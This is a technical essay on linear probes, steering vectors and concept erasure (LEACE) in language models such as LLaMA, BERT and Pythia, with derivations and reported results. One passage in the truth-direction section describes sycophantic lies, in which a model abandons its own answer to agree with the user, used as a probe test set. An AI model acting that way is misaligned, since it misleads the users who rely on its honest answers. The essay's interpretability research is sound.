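Xenos and colleagues could remove the topic direction from their steering vectors only because they had topic labels. An inverse covariance can compensate for irrelevant variation without labels, because the covariance already includes that variation. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied this correction to some of their probes for true and false statements but not others. They also used the probe directions for steering by adding them to the model's activations.

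### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters represent truth in the same way across unrelated topics. They built datasets of simple statements from fixed templates. Statements in the cities dataset place a city in the right or wrong country, and those in the translation dataset give a Spanish word a right or wrong English meaning. Two more datasets compare numbers, one using "larger than" and the other "smaller than". Other datasets add "not" to the statements or join two of them with "and" or "or". They also took three datasets from earlier work, which are more varied and include claims about companies, and used them only for testing.

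A probe trained on such data might detect probable text instead of true text. In the cities dataset, a statement's truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives it. In the negated version the correlation is −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model's most probable country is still France. As a further control, Marks and Tegmark assembled the "likely" dataset, which contains 10,000 nonfactual texts that end in either the most probable next token or the 100th most probable one.

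To decide which activations to probe, they ran the model on a prompt that ended in a true statement, copied single activations into a run on a false one, and measured how far the answer moved toward "TRUE". One influential group of activations is at the end of the statement, including its final period. The probes for the 13B model use the period's activation at layer 15.

### Two mass-mean probes

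The simplest probe in the study uses the difference in means δ as its weight vector. It computes the score δᵀx, with x measured from the mean of the data, and classifies the statement as true if the score is positive. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. The corrected version computes δᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ is the within-class covariance, so its probe direction is Σ⁻¹δ. To compute Σ, they subtract the average true activation from the true examples and the average false activation from the false ones, then take the covariance of what remains.

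The corrected probe is linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936. To see where it comes from, suppose that true and false statements each form a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance Σ, around the means μ₊ and μ₋. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at x is

−½(x − μ₊)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₊) + ½(x − μ₋)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₋) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m),

where m is the midpoint between the means. The terms that are quadratic in x cancel because both classes have the same Σ. If true and false statements are equally common, the density ratio equals the odds that the statement is true, so

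P(true | x) = σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

No classifier can do better on such data. Logistic regression fits a probability of this form, σ(wᵀx + c), so with enough data it finds the same direction, as Marks and Tegmark prove.

They also describe the correction as whitening, because δᵀΣ⁻¹x is the ordinary dot product of the whitened δ and the whitened x. Whitening with the within-class covariance makes each class equally wide in all directions, so the direction from one mean to the other best separates the classes.

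Real activations satisfy the assumptions poorly. The larger-than dataset has 1,980 statements, while an activation in the 13B model has 5,120 coordinates. With fewer examples than coordinates, some hyperplane will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even with random labels. Logistic regression without regularization then moves toward the separator with the widest margin, which need not be Σ⁻¹δ. Σ also has no inverse without regularization. Logistic regression is therefore related to the corrected probe in these experiments, but the two may differ considerably.

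### The correction in two dimensions

Suppose that activations have two coordinates and that δ = (1, 0), so only the first coordinate differs on average between true and false statements. Let the within-class covariance be

Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]].

The second coordinate carries no information about truth by itself, but within each class it has a correlation of 0.91 with the first, so subtracting it removes most of the noise in the first. Multiplying δ by the inverse covariance builds in this subtraction automatically. Σ⁻¹ equals [[1.1, −1], [−1, 1.1]] divided by 0.21, so Σ⁻¹δ points along (1.1, −1), about 42 degrees from δ (cosine 0.74).

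A probe's accuracy depends on how far apart the two classes' average scores are, compared with the spread of scores within a class. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, call this ratio the signal-to-noise ratio:

s = wᵀδ / √(wᵀΣw).

If the scores are Gaussian and the threshold is halfway between the class averages, the accuracy is Φ(s/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The plain probe (1, 0) separates the averages by 1 with a standard deviation of 1.05, so s = 0.95 and the accuracy is about 68%. The corrected probe (1.1, −1) separates them by 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.48, so s = 2.29 and the accuracy is about 87%.

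Marks and Tegmark used the corrected probe only when the test statements came from the same dataset as the training statements, and the plain probe everywhere else. The reason is that the correction relies on a correlation in the training data, which another dataset may not share. Suppose δ and the variances stay the same in the new data, but the covariance between the two coordinates changes:

| Covariance in the new data | Plain probe | Corrected probe |
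|---|---|---|
| 1 (as in training) | 68% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 68% |
| 0 | 68% | 64% |
| −1 | 68% | 60% |

In this example, the correction reduces noise as long as the covariance stays above half its training value. Below that, subtracting the second coordinate adds more noise than it removes.

The study used only one of the two versions on each test set, so its results do not show how much the correction helped. On new datasets, plain mass-mean probes classified about as well as logistic regression in the 13B and 70B models but worse in the 7B model. In the two larger models, every type of probe exceeded 95% accuracy on the Spanish translations after training only on the two kinds of number comparisons.

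### Making the model call false statements true

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the probe's direction. To test whether the model does use it, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two translation statements labeled "TRUE" or "FALSE", followed by a third without a label. They then added a vector along that direction to the activations at the end of the third statement if the statement was false, and subtracted it if the statement was true. None of the probes had been trained on translations.

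They measured how much the shift changed P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"), as a fraction of the normal gap between true and false statements. A value of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse.

| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
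| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger than | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Larger than | Difference in means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
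| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

In the 13B model, the difference in means had the larger effect every time, often by a factor of three or more. Its advantage was smaller and less consistent in the 70B model. When turning true statements false, both directions had effects close to 1 for all four truth datasets, and logistic regression had the larger effect for cities and for cities with negations. When turning false statements true, the difference in means still had the larger effect, but only by 0.03 for cities.

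Both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. The table doesn't directly test whether whitening helps probing and hurts steering, because none of its rows uses Σ⁻¹δ as the shift, and logistic regression is only a rough substitute for it. The shifts also had different lengths.

### How much of the gap is size?

Marks and Tegmark scaled each shift so that, according to the probe itself, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe w, this means finding a number t with wᵀ(tw) = wᵀδ. The shift is therefore

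tw = (wᵀδ / ‖w‖²) w,

which is the projection of δ onto w. Its length is ‖δ‖ times the cosine between w and δ. For the mass-mean probe, w is δ and the shift is δ itself. A logistic shift can never be longer than that, and it is shorter whenever the two directions differ.

The movement along δ shrinks even more, by a factor of the cosine squared. In the two-dimensional example, the corrected probe's shift is (0.55, −0.50). It covers 55% of the distance between the classes in the first coordinate and moves almost as far in the second, where the classes don't differ. If the cosine were 0.3 instead of 0.74, the shift would cover 9% of the distance.

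How much this matters depends on how later layers read truth. As a rough model, suppose they compute a linear score rᵀx and the answer changes in proportion to it. If r pointed in the same direction as the logistic probe, the scaling would guarantee that the two shifts had the same effect. Their effects in the 13B model are far from equal, so its later layers apparently don't read truth the way the logistic probe does. If r pointed along δ instead, the logistic shift's effect would be the other shift's effect multiplied by the squared cosine between δ and the logistic direction. For the 13B probes trained on cities, the logistic shift had 17% to 21% of the other shift's effect, which the linear score would produce at a cosine between 0.4 and 0.5.

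Under that assumption, a longer logistic shift would have closed the gap, but it would also have moved the activations further in irrelevant directions. A fairer comparison would give all shifts the same length, or plot each direction's effect and its damage to the model's other outputs against shift length. The near-equal results in the 70B model are also hard to interpret, because the logistic probe may lie closer to δ there, or both shifts may be large enough to push the answer from true to false almost completely.

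The difference in means from the likely dataset had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the 13B model, although probes trained on that dataset did worse than chance on some truth datasets. Truth and probability correlate at 0.95 in the translation statements, so a shift toward probable text may have been enough to produce these effects. In the 70B model, the difference in means from cities and negations also classified poorly but had the largest false-to-true effect, 0.81. Marks and Tegmark explain neither the strong steering nor the poor classification. At least in these cases, classification accuracy was a poor predictor of how well a direction would steer.

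### Filters and patterns in brain imaging

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where a mental process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that such maps can be badly wrong. In their simplest example, one sensor records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. Someone who read these weights as a map would conclude that the signal is equally strong at both sensors, even though the second sensor doesn't record it.

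Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter. A filter extracts a signal from the data, whereas a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each sensor. In the terms used for language models, a filter w is a probe direction and a pattern a is a displacement. For a single signal, the covariance of the data again converts one into the other:

a ∝ Σw.

A filter's pattern is the covariance between each sensor and the filter's output. For the filter of linear discriminant analysis, the pattern is ΣΣ⁻¹δ = δ, the difference in means. Using the total covariance of the data in place of Σ gives the same direction.

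They tested the distinction on recordings from 59 electrodes on the scalp of a resting person, from which they extracted five brain rhythms. Physics predicts how strongly a rhythm from a small area of the brain should appear at each electrode. Predictions for a single small source had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the five patterns, but only 0.27 to 0.56 with the corresponding filters. Brain researchers still use the conversion, for example on the weights of support vector machines in *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*.

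This is a reason, independent of the intervention table, to read with Σ⁻¹δ and steer with δ. Work on LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, also singles out δ, as the direction that must be removed. But a pattern only describes how activations vary with the label in a dataset, not what later layers do with that variation.

The plain mass-mean probe uses δ as a filter, so its pattern is Σδ, not δ. In the two-dimensional example, Σδ points along (1.35, 1) if Σ is the total covariance. The probe's score therefore covaries with the irrelevant second coordinate nearly as much as with the first, which is why the probe is less accurate.

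Haufe and colleagues also suggest running the conversion backward. Instead of dropping the correction on new data, one can multiply the pattern from the old dataset by the inverse covariance of the new one. In the example with a covariance of −1, this gives a probe along (1.1, 1) and brings the accuracy back to 87%. The method needs no labels for the new data, since the total covariance is sufficient. It does require δ to have the same direction in both datasets, which is uncertain for truth.

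### How far truth directions generalize

Negation is the best-known difficulty. Marks and Tegmark plotted the 13B model's activations and found that the directions separating true from false statements were opposite for cities and negated cities in early layers, perpendicular in later ones, and finally the same. They suggest that the early layers represent something like a close association between a city and a country, which correlates positively with truth in plain statements and negatively in negated ones.

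Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar reversal with centered logistic probes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. Probes trained on plain city statements were almost perfect on held-out ones from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they almost always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers they worked on both. Subtracting a different mean would not fix the early layers, because it shifts every score by the same constant and leaves the ranking unchanged.

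Probes also transferred less well to harder tasks. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two listed cities are in a country. Its AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists.

The choice of probe seems to matter less than the choice of model. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained mass-mean probes, logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negations. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, though success required only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level. The differences between probe types were negligible from Llama-2-13B-Chat upward. They did not test steering.

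*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared difference in means, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression on statements about definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics in Llama-3.3-70B. It judged the methods by how well their probes transferred between domains, and chose logistic regression. Adjusting the probe to the training data's covariance apparently did not hurt transfer much, perhaps because the domains share much of their irrelevant variation. The probes transferred well among the five domains but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains, including the lies, worked on all of them.

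Across pairs of datasets, the ordinary cosine between probes explained only 56% of the variation in transfer AUROC. A cosine weighted by the test data's covariance, with wᵀΣz in place of wᵀz, explained 98%. This weighted cosine equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the two-dimensional example, the plain and corrected probes have an ordinary cosine of 0.74 but a weighted cosine of 0.57.

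Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the result to 24 datasets, including gender classification and general language tasks. The weighted cosine accounted for at least 93% of the variation in every condition, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. According to their theory, the fit is so close because the reference probe, which is trained on the target data, separates the classes so well that its scores nearly match the correct labels. The weighted cosine is then close to the correlation between the other probe's scores and the labels, and that correlation must rise with the probe's accuracy. When the reference probe was a difference in means, the weighted cosine's share fell to 79%.

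The weighted cosine therefore has limited value for predicting transfer, because computing it requires labeled target data that could be used to measure transfer directly. It is more useful as a warning that ordinary cosines can be misleading. For example, Poulis and colleagues found that for simple facts, probes trained on prompts asking whether a statement is correct were nearly orthogonal to probes trained on the bare statements. The low cosine alone would be weak evidence that the model represents truth differently when asked the question. Stronger evidence is that probes trained on bare statements also lost accuracy on the prompts with the question, though for the simplest facts this happened only in certain layers.

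Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues also found a truth direction that classified statements well but steered poorly. They added truth directions to the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and measured the log probability of a correct answer minus that of an incorrect one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction, which classified statements well in every domain, lowered it by 0.07. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions. All the directions were probe weights, which the team didn't multiply by the covariance before adding them. That may have weakened the steering, but it can't easily explain why the general direction did worse, since the specific directions had the same disadvantage.

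## Erasing a concept with a mean and a whitening step

Steering with a fixed vector moves every activation by the same amount, while concept erasure moves each activation by a different amount so that no linear probe can tell which examples had the concept. Researchers use erasure to keep a classifier from relying on gender, for example, or to test whether a language model needs grammatical information by removing it. In *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) derived the smallest edit that does this. The edit shifts each activation along the difference in means δ, and the corrected probe Σ⁻¹δ determines how far.

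### Equal means defeat every linear probe

Belrose and colleagues prove that every linear probe fails to beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean activation.

Equal class means are enough because of Jensen's inequality. For any probe with score wᵀx + c and any convex loss, such as logistic loss, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Equal class means give equal average scores, so the probe does no better than giving every example that same score. Conversely, if the means of two classes differ by δ, a logistic probe can improve on the best constant guess by moving w slightly from zero toward δ.

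An equivalent condition is that the label has zero covariance with every coordinate of the activation. A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that developed LEACE, shows that this covariance is p(1 − p)δ if a share p of the examples have the concept.

The theorem doesn't cover accuracy or AUROC, because neither is a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points this out for AUROC. Suppose every example without the concept scores 0, while nine in ten examples with it score 1 and the rest score −9. Both classes average 0, yet a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it 90% of the time. According to *MANCE* (2026), LEACE also leaves in place differences in the spread of the classes, which nonlinear probes can use. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so the model may still be able to use the concept after erasure.

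### The method step by step

With two classes, LEACE edits an activation x in five steps:

1. Subtract the mean μ of all activations.
2. Whiten the result by multiplying it by Σ^(−1/2).
3. Remove its component along the whitened difference in means, v = Σ^(−1/2)δ.
4. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2).
5. Add μ back.

These steps reduce to one formula. After step 2 the activation is y = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), and step 3 subtracts v(vᵀy)/(vᵀv) from it. Here vᵀy = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) and vᵀv = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Step 4 turns v back into δ, so the edited activation is

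r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The corrected probe computes the fraction from the activation. For the average example with the concept, x − μ is (1 − p)δ, so the fraction is 1 − p and the edit moves it exactly to μ. The edit also moves the average example without the concept to μ.

Other probes could also set the amount. For any w with wᵀδ ≠ 0, subtracting δ · wᵀ(x − μ)/(wᵀδ) makes the class means equal. The average squared length of this edit is

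‖δ‖² (1/s² + p(1 − p)),

where s is the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, as defined for the truth probes. The corrected probe has the highest s, so it gives the smallest edit. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other affine map (a linear map plus a constant) does better.

The term p(1 − p) measures the change needed to bring the class means together, and 1/s² measures the additional change needed when the label is unknown. If the label is known, one can subtract (1 − p)δ from each example with the concept and add pδ to each example without it, which doesn't require the covariance. EleutherAI recommends this version only for frozen models. In preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data, because the edit depends on the label.

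### A worked example

Take the earlier two-dimensional case, with δ = (1, 0) and within-class covariance

Σ = [[1.1, 1], [1, 1.1]].

The corrected probe again points along (1.1, −1), so for a centered activation (x₁, x₂) the fraction is (1.1x₁ − x₂)/1.1, or x₁ − 0.91x₂. The point (1, 1) mostly reflects nuisance variation, because the two coordinates usually rise and fall together within each class. Its fraction is only 0.09, so LEACE moves it to (0.91, 1). Ordinary projection removes the whole first coordinate, leaving (0, 1).

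LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.91x₂, the best linear prediction of that coordinate from the second within a class. When the classes are equally common, the average squared edit is 0.44 for LEACE and 1.35 for ordinary projection.

Belrose and colleagues use the total covariance of the data instead of the within-class covariance, but the answer is the same, because the corrected probe has the same direction with either matrix. Multiplying the total covariance, Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ, by this probe gives

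(Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ) Σ⁻¹δ = δ · (1 + p(1 − p)δᵀΣ⁻¹δ),

which is a multiple of δ. Inverting the total covariance therefore only makes the probe shorter, and its length cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction.

### Oblique and orthogonal projection

LEACE and ordinary projection both move activations along δ. Ordinary projection is orthogonal and leaves the activation with no component along δ. LEACE is an oblique projection that moves each activation to the point where the corrected probe's score is zero. In the example, these points form the line x₁ = 0.91x₂.

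An orthogonal projection isn't the smallest edit that erases a concept, even though it finds the nearest point on a given line or plane. Erasure only requires that δ disappear, so the edited activations don't have to lie on a particular plane, and LEACE uses one closer to the data.

LEACE is also the smallest edit under every inner product. Each coordinate of the edited activation is as close as possible to the original, so reweighting the coordinates doesn't change the solution. The result doesn't depend on the coordinate system either. If every activation x becomes Bx, for an invertible matrix B, then δ becomes Bδ, the fraction keeps its value, and the edited activation becomes B r(x). Ordinary projection lacks this property because it uses δ as a probe without converting it.

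The choice of coordinates can affect conclusions about a model. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a common method, fits a probe, projects out its direction and repeats until new probes fail. Some researchers treat the number of rounds as the number of dimensions the concept occupies. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) constructed data in which an invertible change of coordinates raises the count from one to two, although a single direction still contains all the information about the label. They add that using the covariance to define the geometry is also a choice, and that there is no special reason to think it reflects meaning.

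The disadvantage of oblique projection is that it can make vectors longer. In the example, LEACE moves the centered point (0, 1) to (0.91, 1), which is 35% longer. The maximum stretch factor is one over the cosine between δ and Σ⁻¹δ, so it is large when the two are nearly orthogonal. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) derives a related limit for linear maps that remove one direction but exactly preserve another. If the cosine between the two directions is ρ, the map must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 2.3 at ρ = 0.9.

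When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of a model, the activations at some layers grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in some of the orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The mixture still erases the concept because both maps send δ to zero.

### Why the origin matters for erasure

Adding a fixed vector to an activation has the same effect wherever the origin is. Projection is different, because it has to measure how much of the concept an activation contains, and this requires a zero point. Ordinary projection without a mean subtracts

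δ · δᵀx/‖δ‖² = δ · δᵀ(x − μ)/‖δ‖² + δ · δᵀμ/‖δ‖².

The last term is the common offset along δ. Suppose the class averages are (10.5, 0) and (9.5, 0). Projecting out δ = (1, 0) from the raw activations moves both averages to (0, 0), ten units from where the activations normally are. Centered projection moves them to (10, 0).

A linear probe can't detect the mistake, because the means are equal in both cases. But the model's later layers may respond badly, because they receive activations unlike any from training. In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) found that projecting through zero made one recurrent language model produce nonsense, while restoring a mean component along δ kept its text coherent.

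They restored the component of μ₋, the average of examples without the behavior, whereas LEACE would restore that of μ. Both choices remove the linear information. Using μ gives the smallest edit and puts every activation at an average level of the concept. Using μ₋ sets the concept to the level of examples that lack it, which makes more sense when the aim is to suppress a behavior.

### Experiments on BERT, LLaMA and Pythia

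Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender only at chance level. The accuracy of a classifier that predicted people's professions from the same representations dropped only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between the shares of women and men whose profession it predicted correctly, averaged across professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

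Retraining the profession classifier on the edited representations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158. The gap likely widened because LEACE equalizes the averages for all women and all men, but not for female and male nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes this global condition from a stricter one that must hold within each class of the main task.

They also erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds and still left some information that a classifier could recover. The damage to word prediction peaked at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP, so the layer where BERT appears to rely most on parts of speech depends on the erasure method.

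In the largest experiment, Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of seven language models. They fitted the erasers in order, from the first layer to the last, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at the next. They compared LEACE with spectral attribute removal (SAL), which for two classes is the same as ordinary projection along δ, and with the removal of random directions. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte (lower is better). The last column is the loss from guessing tokens by their overall frequency.

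| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

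LEACE did less damage than SAL in every model. But SAL lacks both the mean correction and the covariance correction, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped. Some of SAL's damage may come from removing the common offset.

The results are also weaker evidence about grammar than they appear. With SAL, all seven models did worse than guessing by token frequency. With LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did too. Guessing by frequency requires no grammar, so these edits must have damaged more than the models' use of parts of speech.

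### Later comparisons with plain projection

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) compared LEACE with difference-in-means projection on BERT. They erased three grammatical properties, then measured how well a new probe could recover each one and how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without an edit, BERT predicted the right word 94.1% of the time.

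| Erased property | Probe, plain | Probe, LEACE | Words, plain | Words, LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 14.3% | 14.3% | 79.5% | 86.8% |
| Fine part of speech | 16.7% | 16.3% | 65.4% | 71.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 24.1% | 25.9% | 86.9% | 90.2% |

Both methods removed about the same amount of information, but LEACE hurt word prediction less each time, by 3 to 7 percentage points. We would expect this if the whitening step preserves useful variation. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues still recommend trying plain projection first because it is faster, and adding LEACE if control tests raise doubts.

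Marshall and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments, LEACE and similar methods did not make their steering more consistent and often made it worse. They give no numbers or explanation.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that the two methods are the same if the activations have mean zero and covariance equal to the identity. The activations of many language models are strongly anisotropic, so they are far from meeting this condition.

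### When the covariance is unknown or shifts

The case for plain projection is that it needs fewer estimates. Both methods must estimate δ, and errors in δ leave some of the concept behind on new data. Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough*, calculated how much remains for Gaussian data in d dimensions. If each class has n examples and the best probe has signal-to-noise ratio s, the expected share of s² that survives is about

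d / (d + ns²/2).

For 768 dimensions and s = 2, even halving s² requires about 384 examples per class, and it lowers the best probe's accuracy only from 84% to about 76%. The erasure may still look perfect on the examples used to fit it, because their class means are exactly equal after erasure.

The formula is the same for plain projection and LEACE, so using the covariance doesn't remove more of the concept. It only affects how much else changes, and a poor estimate can increase that distortion. When Aimoldin and colleagues simulated data whose true covariance was the identity, LEACE left the same share of the concept as plain projection but distorted the data more, because it used an estimated covariance while plain projection implicitly used the true one.

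A shift in the covariance has a similar effect. Suppose only the covariance between the two coordinates changes in new data, as in the truth-probe example. Both maps still send δ to zero, so both make the class means equal. The average squared edit of plain projection stays at 1.35. LEACE's edit grows from 0.44 to 1.35 when the covariance falls from 1 to 0.5, to 2.26 when it falls to 0, and to 4.08 at −1. Plain projection is therefore safer against large shifts, but only in the sense that it changes the data less.

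EleutherAI gives another worst-case argument for using δ when one doesn't know how the model reads a concept. Any linear readout that beats a constant guess must have a positive dot product with δ, so adding δ raises every such readout, and no other direction guarantees this. But the proof is about adding a vector, and it gives no reason to prefer plain projection over LEACE, since both move activations along δ and differ only in how far.

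The mean is much easier to estimate than the covariance. When there is too little data for a reliable covariance, one can still use centered plain projection, x − δ · δᵀ(x − μ)/‖δ‖², which keeps the common offset and cannot lengthen a centered activation.

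## Covariance corrections to steering vectors in middle layers

LEACE needs the covariance to determine how far to move each activation, because it is applied without knowing whether the example has the concept. Steering from one class to another is simpler because only one class has to move. When toxic text is steered to become non-toxic, for example, text that is already non-toxic can stay as it is. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) found in *Representation Surgery* that the smallest edit of this kind is to add δ, which does not depend on the covariance.

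### The smallest edit that matches the means

Suppose the source class has mean μ₋ and the target class has mean μ₊. An edit moves each source activation x by some displacement d(x). Singh and colleagues require the edited source activations to have the mean μ₊, so the displacements must average to δ = μ₊ − μ₋. Their average squared length is then

average of ‖d(x)‖² = ‖δ‖² + average of ‖d(x) − δ‖².

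The last term is zero only if every activation moves by exactly δ. Singh and colleagues prove the result for affine maps, but this argument also covers nonlinear maps. It holds for every inner product too, because the last term can't be negative under any inner product. Measuring the edit in whitened coordinates therefore gives the same steering vector.

A covariance matters only if one asks for more than equal means. Singh and colleagues also solve the problem in which the edited source activations must have the target's covariance, Σ₊, as well as its mean. The smallest affine edit sends x to μ₊ + W(x − μ₋), with

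W = Σ₋^(−1/2) (Σ₋^(1/2) Σ₊ Σ₋^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₋^(−1/2).

If Σ₋ = diag(4, 0.25) and Σ₊ = diag(1, 0.25), then W = diag(0.5, 1). The map halves each activation's distance from the mean along the first axis and leaves its distance along the second unchanged. If the two covariances are equal, W is the identity and the map only adds δ. In both cases the mean activation moves by δ, so the correction changes the spread of activations around the shifted mean but not the steering vector.

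In one experiment, Singh and colleagues moved men's biographies toward women's and trained a classifier to predict professions. The table shows the typical gap between the shares of men and women whose profession the classifier got right.

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Means matched | Means and covariances matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
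| Llama 2 7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Matching the covariances reduced the gap in every model but lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points compared with matching the means alone. In a second test, on dialect, the two maps did about equally well.

They also steered GPT-2 Large away from toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 25% to 16% with δ and to 9% with the covariance map. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a larger model, rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with δ and to 30.7 with the covariance map. They tried only one strength for each map, so a larger multiple of δ might have achieved the same trade-off. All these edits were at the last layer, so they don't show how either map would perform in middle layers.

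### Between the corrected probe and the difference in means

The more common proposal for the middle layers is to steer with Σ⁻¹δ, the direction of the corrected probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested it together with a range of compromises between it and δ:

(Σ + αI)⁻¹δ, scaled to length 1.

Σ is the within-class covariance, and α is measured in units of τ, the average variance per dimension. A small α corrects δ strongly, while a very large α leaves its direction almost unchanged. At α = 100τ, a direction with variance τ loses 1% of its weight, while one with variance 1,000τ loses 91%. A mild correction therefore mostly suppresses the few directions in which activations vary most.

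They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, at a layer slightly before the middle. They compared all directions at the same level of side effect, which they defined as the average change in next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences. Marks and Tegmark's truth experiments had no such control.

The best α for reading a concept was near τ in all six combinations of model and concept. The AUROC there was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for δ. The best α for steering was between 10τ and 316τ, which gives a direction much closer to δ.

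The best probe was a poor steering vector for truthfulness. At α = τ, it had only 21% to 64% of δ's effect on the model's preference for true answers. No direction clearly beat δ, and the largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen.

For sentiment, a mild correction made the effect 27% to 56% larger than δ did. But Sadeghi and Becker had computed the directions from Yelp reviews and steered on different texts. When they used matching texts, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The correction may have helped mainly by removing variation peculiar to the reviews.

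In 59 of 60 combinations, across ten layers per model, the best steering direction was at least as close to δ as the best probe. This is good evidence against steering with a probe direction by default. It doesn't rule out a mild covariance correction, especially when the texts that supply δ differ from those one wants to steer.

### Estimating a covariance from a few hundred prompts

One problem with Σ⁻¹δ is that we rarely have enough data to compute it. With 300 prompts in two classes, the estimated within-class variance is exactly zero in at least 3,798 of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 dimensions.

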